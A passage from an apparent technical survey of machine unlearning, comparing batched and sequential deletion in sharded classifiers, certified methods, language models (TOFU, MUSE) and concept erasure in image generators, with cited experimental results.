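| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 20,100 | 499,900 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 149,900 | 47,600 | 2,998,200 | 49,900 |

Handling 60 requests in one batch reduces SISA's work to about a third, but it reduces the work of ordinary retraining to a sixtieth, because the model is retrained once instead of 60 times. For that batch, sharding saves only about 5% compared with retraining the undivided model. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the gain from sharding disappears once a batch has more than about three requests per shard.

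Their measured savings shrink in the same way. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. For 39 requests on ImageNet, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct label was among the model's top five predictions 19.45 percentage points less often. Each ImageNet shard holds about 64 images per class, too few to train a good model. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces this loss. When Bourtoule and colleagues did so for CIFAR-100 with ten shards, accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

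An operator who can wait for 60 requests therefore has little reason to shard. Retraining one undivided model takes almost the same amount of computation and avoids the loss of accuracy. SISA is most useful when requests are rare and each needs a quick response. Bourtoule and colleagues expected about one request per million data points, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. The rate can be far higher for data brokers. By late November 2026, 600,000 people had used California's deletion platform, about 1.5% of the state's population.

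### Where the deleted points fall

Erasing a whole class affects every shard when the shards are filled at random. If an operator divides CIFAR-10 into 20 shards, each shard holds about 250 of the 5,000 trucks, and the probability that a given shard contains no trucks is around 10^−111. Dividing each shard into 50 slices doesn't help, because the first slice usually contains about five trucks, so training has to start again from the beginning. Removing 5,000 random images would require just as much retraining, since only the size of the batch matters when the shards are random.

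The operator can change this by sorting the data by class. ARCANE, an exact method that Yan, Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains one model per class. To erase trucks, the operator deletes the truck model and leaves the others alone. Removing part of a class requires retraining only that class's model. The design suits random requests less well, because ten of them affect about 6.5 of ten class models on average (10(1 − 0.9^10)), although each model is fairly small.

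ARCANE uses one-class models, which learn what typical members of a class look like. Filling SISA's shards by class would not work, because a classifier trained only on trucks would label every image "truck". The disadvantage of one-class models is that none of them directly learns the difference between a truck and a car, which probably matters most for similar classes.

Sorting also works for tables. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, studied neural networks that help a database answer queries. They sorted census records by age, split them into five shards, then deleted everyone in an age range that covered about 10% of the rows. In three database tasks, retraining only the affected models was about 8 to 10 times as fast as ordinary retraining. Part of the speedup came from slicing and from using smaller networks in the shards.

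On one task, estimating how many rows a query will return, the sorted shards' average relative error after the deletion was nearly three times that of an ordinary retrained model. Each network had trained on a narrow range of ages and did poorly on queries that covered a wider range. The researchers also knew in advance which column the deletion would use, and a real operator often would not.

An operator who knows only which users are likely to request deletion can still use that knowledge when assigning data to shards. Bourtoule and colleagues imagine a company with users in three countries. One country supplies 10% of the data, and its users are ten times as likely to request deletion as those in the largest country. That country then accounts for about half of all requests. If the operator spreads its users across all the shards, almost every shard will soon need retraining.

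Bourtoule and colleagues instead sort the examples by their probability of deletion and fill each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a fixed limit. This puts the data of people who are likely to withdraw in a few small shards that take little computation to retrain. On the house-number photographs, this reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They also warn that this grouping may make predictions less fair. For example, if members of one minority are especially likely to withdraw, the few models trained on their data could be outvoted every time.

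### What waiting saves, and who bears the risk

A company that answers users' queries with a model has another reason to postpone deletions. *ERASER* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple policies and an attack on each. Under the first, the company stops answering queries whenever a deletion request arrives and resumes after updating the model. Malicious data owners could keep the service from ever answering by timing each request to arrive just as the previous update ends.

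Under the second policy, the company keeps answering from the old model until enough requests accumulate. In the meantime, anyone who queries the model can run a membership inference attack on data whose owner has already asked for deletion. If the request concerns poisoned or copyrighted data, the harm also continues. Hu and colleagues consider this delay a breach of the law, which they read as requiring immediate erasure. That is stricter than the deadlines described earlier.

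ERASER is a compromise built on SISA. It postpones a deletion only while it can certify that the deletion would not change the answer to the current query. It can do this because SISA's separate models vote on each answer. Suppose a company has 20 models, and the pending requests affect 4 of them. Of the other 16, 13 predict "shirt" and 3 predict "coat". Even if all 4 affected models predicted "coat" after retraining, "shirt" would still win by 13 votes to 7, so the company can answer "shirt" at once and retrain later.

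When an answer might change, the company must either make the user wait for the retraining or handle the query another way. Hu and colleagues offer seven variants of ERASER for different priorities. Across four datasets and four models, ERASER reduced the delay in answering queries by up to 99% and computation by up to 31%, compared with a baseline that ignores queries when it schedules unlearning. The delay falls because most users no longer wait for retraining, and the computation falls because ERASER processes the postponed deletions as a batch.

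Random requests can't be postponed this way for long. Ten pending requests affect about 8 of 20 shards. In the worst case, an answer is then safe only if at least 11 of the 12 unaffected models agree on it. After about 14 requests, half of the shards are affected, and the overall vote could be tied even if all the unaffected models agree. A request to erase a whole class affects every shard, so under this worst-case reasoning the company could not safely postpone it for even one query. A certificate that used more information about the models might allow a longer delay.

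The requester still bears some risk. A certificate that the label will stay the same protects against people who see only that label. If the company also reports probabilities, these may change after the deletion even if the label doesn't, and an attacker could use the difference. The data also continues to influence the weights until the company retrains, so anyone who steals the model before then gets weights that still reflect the data.

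Immediate deletion also creates a privacy risk. Someone who can query the model before and after a single deletion knows that any difference comes from one request. If the company removes a thousand people's data together, it is harder to attribute a change to any one of them because their effects are mixed. But batching can also conceal a change that someone would have wanted to know about, as with Bob in Cianfarani and Cohen's example.

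### Do errors build up over a sequence?

Exact methods produce the same distribution of models whether they delete a fixed list of points together or one at a time. Approximate methods may not, and there are theoretical reasons to expect either approach to work better.

The effect of removing points is easier to predict in small steps. In the theorem that Kleiman and colleagues adapted, the error bound grows with the square of the share of data removed, so five removals of 2% each have a combined bound a fifth as large as one removal of 10%. The bounds that Guo and colleagues prove for their correction step also grow with the square of the number of points removed in one batch, but only in proportion to the number removed one at a time.

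Removing points in sequence has this advantage only if each step is recalculated accurately from the current model and earlier errors don't grow later. Heuristic methods don't reliably meet either condition. For example, when Zhao and colleagues split a forget set at random and unlearned the parts in turn, fine-tuning and NegGrad+ did worse. Removing a class in sequence also doesn't spread the difficulty evenly across the steps, because the largest change comes when the last examples of the class are removed.

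Bui and colleagues designed their sequential experiments as a severe test. They removed class 5 of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 in five rounds. They also removed one of the four topics in the news dataset AG-News from a fine-tuned Llama 2 in three rounds. The table shows accuracy after the last round, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: retain | CIFAR-10: test | AG-News: forget | AG-News: retain | AG-News: test |
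|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.6% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Retrained model | 0% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 0% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 59.2% | 95.6% | 85.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 5.6% | 25.3% | 22.6% | 0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Random relabelling | 0% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 0% | 79.2% | 59.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 9.7% | 96.5% | 73.1% |
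| Stochastic CureNewton | 17.0% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 16.5% | 89.0% | 70.3% |

Gradient ascent ruined the news classifier. In all three runs, its retain accuracy was exactly one third and its test accuracy exactly one quarter, the scores a model would get by assigning one of the three remaining labels to every item. SCRUB performed well on both sequences, and stochastic CureNewton kept most of its accuracy but forgot less.

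These results don't show how much of the damage came from repetition, because they don't include the same classes erased in one operation. Gradient ascent and random relabelling had also damaged the FashionMNIST model in a single batch. Another experiment suggests that five rounds don't always ruin a model. When Bui and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 sequence on the network they had deliberately overfitted, random relabelling kept 95.0% accuracy on the retained images instead of 18.7%. SCRUB did worse there, scoring 85.9% against the retrained model's 99.9%. The damage therefore depended on how the original model was trained, not only on the number of rounds.

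When retraining is quick, waiting for several requests and retraining once can be faster than unlearning after each one. On CIFAR-10, stochastic CureNewton took about 42 seconds per round, or 209 seconds for five rounds. Retraining took about 125 seconds, so an operator who waited for all five requests could have retrained once in less time and got an exact result. But for Llama 2, unlearning was faster, taking about 256 seconds for three rounds compared with 4,792 seconds to retrain once.

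SCRUB would not save time on Llama 2 whether points are removed together or one request at a time, since one round took 6,796 seconds. SCRUB needs one pass over the forget set and another over the retain set, whereas Bui and colleagues had trained the model for only one pass over the data.

### One deletion compared with five

The database study compares the two approaches more directly. Kurmanji and colleagues deleted a tenth of a table's rows at once, then deleted the same rows from a fresh copy of the model in five smaller steps. The rows formed a continuous range, such as people of certain ages or land at certain elevations, so this was closer to erasing a class than a random subset. The networks had to answer queries correctly afterwards. For example, if everyone aged 32 has been deleted, a query counting people of that age should return zero.

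Over the five steps, fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB stayed close to retraining on queries about the remaining rows, and their errors did not accumulate. The errors of plain gradient ascent grew with each step. So did those of a model left unchanged, because more of what it had learned became out of date.

On the census table, each method had almost the same accuracy after one large deletion as after five small ones. On a 580,000-row table of forest data, one large deletion worked better for retraining and NegGrad+ when the network estimated sums and counts, but not when it estimated how many rows a query would return. Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the data and the task.

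Retraining after the fifth small deletion uses the same rows as retraining after the large one, so the two should perform equally well on average. A difference between them most likely comes from chance variation in training, and the similar difference for NegGrad+ may have the same cause. It is safest to conclude that neither approach had a clear advantage in accuracy.

The time saved by fine-tuning depended on the task. For the network that estimated sums and counts on the census table, fine-tuning was about 11 times as fast as retraining, so five rounds of the same length would take less than half as long as retraining once. For the network that estimated numbers of rows, fine-tuning was only 1.8 times as fast, so five rounds would take almost three times as long as retraining once.

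Some methods require lengthy preparation that saves time only over many requests. SALA, for example, needs per-example targets, which Xiao and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate once and reuse for later requests. On CIFAR-10, the slower way of preparing them takes 13 hours, which saves time overall after about 30 requests if the developer would otherwise retrain for each one. If all 30 can wait for a single batch, retraining once takes far less time than the preparation. The stored targets may also become less accurate after many deletions, because they describe models trained on data that the operator no longer has.

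### The order of the requests

When an approximate method handles several requests one at a time, the final model can depend on their order. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a fixed set of pending requests, with the same method and amount of work per request.

A model with a single weight shows why order matters. Suppose each update halves the current weight w and adds a number b that depends on the request:

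w ← 0.5w + b

Let b be 1 for request A and 3 for request B, and let the weight start at zero. Processing A and then B gives 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5. Processing B and then A gives 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. If a third request with b = 2 follows, the results are 3.75 and 3.25, so the difference has halved. Each further update halves it again, so the most recent requests have the most influence on the final weight.

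Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in full networks when they removed several CIFAR-100 superclasses (groups of related classes) from a ResNet-18 in different orders. They scored each final model by how far its outputs on 2,000 test images were from those of retrained models. When two sequences had the same last two requests, only 6.9% of the typical difference in score remained with NegGrad+ and 10.2% with SalUn. With four requests, the result depended mainly on the last one for NegGrad+ and generally on the last two for SalUn.

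An operator might therefore put the most delicate removal last, but the score only partly supports this choice. The score tracked accuracy on the retained groups more closely than accuracy on the deleted ones, so the order with the best score is not necessarily the one that forgets most. Later updates may repair damage from an early removal, as happened with SalUn in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but they might also restore some of what it had erased.

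Finding the best order is difficult in general. Eight requests have 40,320 possible orders, and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem can be NP-hard even when each request is a single well-behaved training step. No known algorithm quickly solves every large case of an NP-hard problem.

A good removal order is much easier to find for simple linear classifiers trained on fixed image features, where eight trial sequences were enough to find a sorting rule that picked the best of all 40,320 orders. For full networks, Wang and colleagues used 112 trial sequences per model to learn how order affected the score. They present this as a test of whether the pattern carries over to new orders, not as an efficient search. An operator with enough computing time for 112 sequences would usually do better to retrain the model once.

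An operator can choose the order of removals only after letting requests accumulate. If the operator deletes data as each request arrives, the requesters determine the order. The order doesn't matter if the operator removes all the pending data in one update or retrains, because the result then depends only on which data remain.

### How guarantees weaken with the size of the batch

Certified methods also have difficulty with large batches, because a differential-privacy guarantee of ε for one example weakens to kε for a group of k, a rule known as group privacy. Removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k examples one after another can change it by a factor of at most (e^ε)^k = e^(kε).

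With ε = 0.1 per example, ε for ten examples is 1, which still meaningfully limits how much probabilities can differ, to a factor of about 2.7. For a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, ε is 500 and the factor is about 10^217, which rules out practically nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The second number in the guarantee, δ, also grows, becoming about 25 times as large for ten examples.

If a company trains with differential privacy and plans to leave the model unchanged when deletion requests arrive, more careful mathematics cannot give it a strong guarantee for a whole class. Such a guarantee for all 5,000 truck images together would mean that a model trained with them behaves almost like one trained without them. A model trained without them cannot recognise trucks, so the company's model could hardly do so either. The formula depends only on the number of examples, so it also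 gives 500 for a random 5,000 images, even though the actual change is much smaller.

An unlearning method can remove more examples than differential privacy alone because it changes the model once the data to remove is known. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) measure this advantage by *deletion capacity*, the largest number of examples that a method can remove, whichever they are, while keeping its ε and δ and staying within 0.01 of the lowest possible test loss. For n examples and a model with d parameters, they show that differential privacy alone generally guarantees a capacity of about n/√d, and that their unlearning method raises it to about n/d^(1/4). With 50,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, that is 500 and 5,000, although constant factors could change both figures considerably.

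Although the second figure equals the size of a CIFAR-10 class, the method could not necessarily certify removing one. Deletion capacity is defined by test loss on the original mix of data. Without trucks in its training data, even a perfectly retrained model gets every truck in the test set wrong, which would normally push the loss above the permitted limit. The measure therefore suits random subsets and scattered requests, where the model should stay accurate on everything. The results also assume a convex training objective, which deep networks don't have.

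*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that, for high-dimensional data, a gradient-ascent step of the right size brings a simple kind of neural network close to a solution for the retained data. A batch is easiest to remove when its inputs point in nearly unrelated directions, as random high-dimensional inputs do, because the correction for one hardly affects the others. Images from a single class, such as photographs of trucks, have much more in common, so erasing a class may not be as easy.

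### Guarantees for a stream of requests

A certificate for a stream has to allow for errors left over from earlier requests. Suppose each update adds an error of at most τ to the weights and multiplies the existing error by ρ. If e_t is the largest possible error after t requests, then

e_t = ρe_(t−1) + τ

If ρ is 1, the errors add up to at most 100τ after 100 requests. If ρ is 0.9, each update also shrinks the old error, and the total never exceeds τ/(1 − 0.9), or 10τ. Under the rule that Shang and colleagues give for a single release, the noise needed to hide an error is proportional to the error's size. After 100 requests, the operator with ρ = 1 would need ten times as much noise as the one with ρ = 0.9, and more with every further request. Periodic retraining resets the error to zero.

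Proving that errors shrink is easiest for convex objectives, where training from different starting points leads towards the same solution. Chien and colleagues rely on convexity for their noisy training method, whose guarantee covers both batch and sequential removal. In a deep network, two slightly different models can move apart during further training, so ρ may be greater than 1.

Publishing every intermediate model also weakens the guarantee. If each of ten releases has an ε of 0.1, the simplest analysis adds these values, giving an ε of 1 for someone who sees all ten. A single update for the whole batch could instead be certified directly at 0.1, but it would need more noise than a single small update if its error were larger.

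Many guarantees also assume that people choose their deletions without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption matters even for SISA, which assigns examples to shards at random only once. If people decide whether to withdraw after seeing how the models behave, the examples left in each shard are no longer a random division of the remaining data. The resulting models can differ from those that retraining from scratch would produce, and the paper uses this difference in a practical attack. Its remedy uses differential privacy to limit what the published models reveal about the random assignment. Handling requests in batches gives people fewer models to react to, but anyone who has seen the original model can still base their first request on it.

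## Does the distinction carry over to language and image-generating models?

The distinction carries over only roughly. Removing scattered documents from a language model is much like erasing a random subset, and removing a topic, an author or a visual concept is something like erasing a class. But generative models have no labels marking where a topic ends, and a model can retain a fact even after every document in the forget set is removed.

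### What takes the place of a class

An operator can find every truck in a classifier's training data by its label, then check that the model never answers "truck" again. A language model instead produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, contrast the tens of classes in typical image experiments with the roughly 50,000 tokens a language model can choose from at each step. One could call each token a class, but erasing the token "fiction" would remove an ordinary word from the model's vocabulary, not a topic. Whole outputs don't work as classes either, because there is no fixed list of them. (A language model can also serve as a classifier, as Llama 2 did in the AG-News experiment, and then classes have their usual meaning.)

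Researchers therefore define the batch by what the text is about. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes entity-level forgetting, which covers everything about a person, from instance-level forgetting, which covers only the answer to one question about that person. An entity is the closest counterpart of a class, because the forget set is supposed to contain every example of it. A random selection of documents is the closest counterpart of a random subset, because similar documents stay in the retain set.

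The target of zero accuracy doesn't carry over, because no output is unique to one author. Suppose an operator removes everything about a novelist who writes historical fiction. The phrase "historical fiction" still occurs in retained text about other novelists, so a retrained model may guess it when asked what the removed novelist writes.

The usual metric, ROUGE, also gives models some credit when they don't know the answer, because it measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama 2 scored 0.36 out of 1 on questions about Maini and colleagues' invented authors before it had trained on them, and 0.98 afterwards. Since these authors don't exist, the 0.36 can't reflect knowledge of them and probably comes from repeating names and phrases in the question. A score of zero after unlearning would therefore indicate damage to the model rather than more thorough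 forgetting.

### Facts outside the forget set

No label identifies every document that states a given fact. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Harry Potter books. A model may also learn their contents from Wikipedia articles and social media posts, which remain after the novels are removed.

A fact can survive even when no retained document states it. Suppose an operator removes every statement that Clara was born in Lyon, but leaves in the statements that Paul was born there and that Clara is his twin. A model could still infer Clara's birthplace. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that most unlearning methods overlook such connections because they remove facts one by one. In their experiments on real encyclopedic data, even related facts that the model held with low confidence could substantially undermine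 the removal.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. A model retrained without the novels would still train on the Wikipedia articles, so an unlearned model that can name Harry's school may match it. That could satisfy a publisher who objects to copying the text, but someone who wants a home address forgotten needs the fact itself to be gone. Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between untraining and unlearning applies here, with the added difficulty that nobody can be sure they have found every relevant document. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) similarly describes fundamental mismatches in generative AI between the technical methods and what people hope to achieve with them.

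Maini and colleagues expect the right to be forgotten to matter mostly for people who appear in few documents, such as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning.

### TOFU's invented authors

TOFU avoids the problem of outside sources by using fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 whole authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Unlearned models are compared with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

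The test of forgetting, called forget quality, starts from a *truth ratio* for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

Both probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If a model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.3 and the correct one 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no information about the author might assign 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference, and a value below 0.05 means it detects one.

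Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods. With the smallest forget set, the methods left the models about as useful as before, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on Llama 2. With the larger sets, some models reached high forget quality but became unusable, and some began to produce gibberish.

Results for forget sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that larger batches are easier to forget or do more damage to the model. Each method made five passes over the forget set in mini-batches of 32, which comes to about 6 updates for 2 authors and 60 for 20. Much of the extra damage may come from the extra updates. The statistical test also becomes stricter as the set grows. With 40 questions, the two distributions of ratios must differ by about 0.30 at their widest point before the p-value falls below 0.05, while with 400 questions a difference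 of 0.10 is enough.

Forgetting also affected related knowledge. When Maini and colleagues removed ten invented authors from Llama 2 by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained pairs, accuracy fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning can destroy harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't test. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. Ko and colleagues generated the questions to look for lost knowledge, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

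Later methods did much better on TOFU's measure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 when unlearning two authors. For ten authors, *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) raised it from 0.09 to 0.79 without reducing the model's usefulness. Its method adjusts how strongly it unlearns each example and discourages the model from going past an estimate of what a retrained model would answer. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that without such a limit, the loss on the forget set eventually exceeds the retrained model's, the same overshooting seen in classifiers.

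### News articles and novels in MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one forget set of each kind from real text. For NEWS, they divided BBC articles at random into forget, retain and unseen sets, so the forget set is a random subset of documents. For BOOKS, the forget set is the whole Harry Potter series, while the retain set consists of articles from a fan wiki about the series. BOOKS therefore only partly resembles erasing a whole class, because the model is meant to keep closely related material.

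The table shows three word-overlap scores from 0 to 100. "Text" measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the forget set match the originals, "facts" how well it answers questions about those passages, and "kept" how well it answers questions about the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the forgotten text becomes less likely. The versions of NPO and gradient ascent marked "with penalty" also penalise changes to the model's predictions on retained text.

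| Model | NEWS: text | NEWS: facts | NEWS: kept | BOOKS: text | BOOKS: facts | BOOKS: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO with penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
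| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The retrained models score about the same on facts from the random articles as on facts from the novels. With a classifier, the retrained models' scores on a random subset and on a whole class would be very different.

The methods with a penalty did more harm on BOOKS than on NEWS. NPO lowered the "kept" score by about 10 points on NEWS and about 22 on BOOKS. The drop was probably larger on BOOKS because the wiki covers the same characters and events as the novels, but the two experiments used different base models, which may also explain part of the difference.

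"Who's Harry Potter" trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then steers the original's predictions away from the copy's. On BOOKS, this removed nearly all of the forget set's wording but almost none of its facts.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the NEWS forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and the models became less useful as it grew. As with TOFU, part of the decline may come from the procedure, because they checked usefulness only after each full pass over the forget set. A set four times as large therefore allowed four times as many updates before the first check.

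### Forgetting text in chunks

In 2022, Jang and colleagues reported that unlearning damages a language model less when done in several steps than in one. They applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, until the target passages were no easier to predict or extract than unseen text. The goal is the same when unlearning a random subset from a classifier. The passages, each 200 tokens long, were randomly sampled from a collection chosen because models easily reproduce its text, so there was much more to unlearn than in an ordinary random subset.

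Jang and colleagues found that removing 32 passages at once did little harm, but removing 128 at once substantially lowered average accuracy on nine general benchmarks. When they split the same 128 passages into four chunks of 32 and removed the chunks one after another, accuracy hardly fell. Forgotten chunks stayed forgotten, and later ones took fewer updates than the first.

Liu and colleagues' work suggests why the later chunks were quicker. They found that updates for one part of the forget set also raise the loss on parts the method hasn't reached yet. This saves work when those parts are due for removal anyway, but it also means the whole model is drifting.

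The drift becomes harmful as more chunks are unlearned. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that when the same method was tested on OPT, another model with 2.7 billion parameters, average classification accuracy fell by more than 18% after ten chunks of 32 passages. Lee and colleagues also found that usefulness tended to fall with each of four successive requests, although each request covered 0.8 million tokens instead of 32 short passages.

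Chunking can still work when the operator also trains on retained text. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system in Ramakrishna and colleagues' competition, which combined chunks of the forget set with a much larger sample of retained documents. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the system averaged 0.71 across measures of forgetting, resistance to membership inference and general knowledge, compared with 0.49 for the runner-up. The system also changed only a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't show how much the chunks contributed.

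Later work therefore supports only part of the early finding. Splitting a moderate batch into smaller removals can prevent the damage of one large removal, but repeating plain gradient ascent indefinitely is still unsafe.

### High scores, recoverable facts

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of whether a good benchmark score means that information is hard to recover. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested four fine-tuning and two prompt-based unlearning methods on one small model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using TOFU's 200 fictional authors. 何 (2026) reports in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* that the fine-tuning methods maintained their forgetting better when the forget set was large.

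*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), the paper behind the post, reports that several fine-tuning methods had a forget quality above 0.91. However, deliberate attempts still recovered the supposedly forgotten information almost as often as from a model with no unlearning.

The two results are compatible because forget quality compares models only on a fixed set of ordinary questions. A model can match the retrained model on those questions and still differ on others. Similarly, a classifier can reach zero accuracy on a class while its features still distinguish that class.

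Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some recovery tests introduce so much new information that they re-teach the model what it had forgotten. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks. As with the relearning audits for classifiers, a retrained model is a useful control. The Microsoft study is good evidence against trusting a high TOFU score alone, but it used one small model that learned about invented people through brief fine-tuning. Its results may not apply to larger models or to facts learned in their main training.

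### Erasing a concept from an image generator

In an image generator, a concept, such as horses, corresponds to a class. An operator usually starts from the concept's name instead of a list of training pictures, and wants the model to stop drawing it whatever the user asks for. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, September 2026) examines how removing a concept affects related ones in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps.

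Their measure of entanglement differs from the one for classifiers. They record the network's internal activations halfway through the generation of many pictures, so that each concept occupies a region in the space of activations. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

κ = volume of the target's region shared with other concepts / volume of the target's region

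In practice they estimate κ by counting. If 81 of 100 horse activations lie close to an activation from a related concept, κ is 0.81. "Close" means within the median distance between two horse activations. The estimates were 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

Wang and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how far erasure must shift the activations of other concepts:

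average shift ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any request still produces the target, and L describes how quickly a picture's content can change as the activations change. If ε and L are the same for both, the limit is 3.3 times as large for dogs as for castles. With STEREO, the most aggressive of the 13 methods tested, the measured shift in related concepts was 3.4 times as large for dogs as for castles.

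The table shows averages over the five concepts. The first column gives the share of pictures without the target when the request names it. The second column gives the share that still contain the target when the request only hints at it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. The last column gives the success rate for related concepts, as a percentage of the original model's rate.

| Method | Target gone when named | Target drawn from hints | Related concepts kept |
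|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method removed the named target more than 90% of the time while keeping over 80% of the related concepts. The damage was mostly limited to related concepts, since STEREO still kept 70.8% of unrelated ones. STEREO's score for related concepts fell steadily as entanglement increased, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

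Some of this "damage" is arguably correct erasure. The related concepts for dogs include puppies and labradors, and those for horses include mares and foals. A model that has forgotten dogs shouldn't draw labradors. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the horses' coefficient of 0.81, so a high κ may partly reflect examples of the target in the list of neighbours. The loss of donkeys after STEREO erased horses is clearer evidence of unwanted damage.

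The theorem also rules out less than the title suggests. It proves only that activations must shift, which need not make pictures of donkeys worse. A model retrained from scratch without horses could have completely different activations and still draw donkeys well. In addition, κ is a share of the target's region, while the shift is an average over requests for all other concepts. If horses overlapped completely with donkeys and with nothing else, κ would be 1, but requests for castles might not be affected at all. The proof needs a further assumption to connect κ to the average shift.

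The link between overlap and damage was weaker in a wider test. Wang and colleagues tested four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars as well, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.83. Across that range, the average score for related concepts fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. On SDXL, a newer model, one method again did more damage to the neighbours of more entangled concepts, but only three concepts were tested. The coefficient for castles was 0.72 on SDXL, compared with 0.27 on the earlier model, so an operator has to measure entanglement separately for each model. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, the same method kept only 36% to 41% of related concepts and at least 95% of unrelated ones, but the researchers couldn't measure overlap reliably enough to test whether it predicted the damage.
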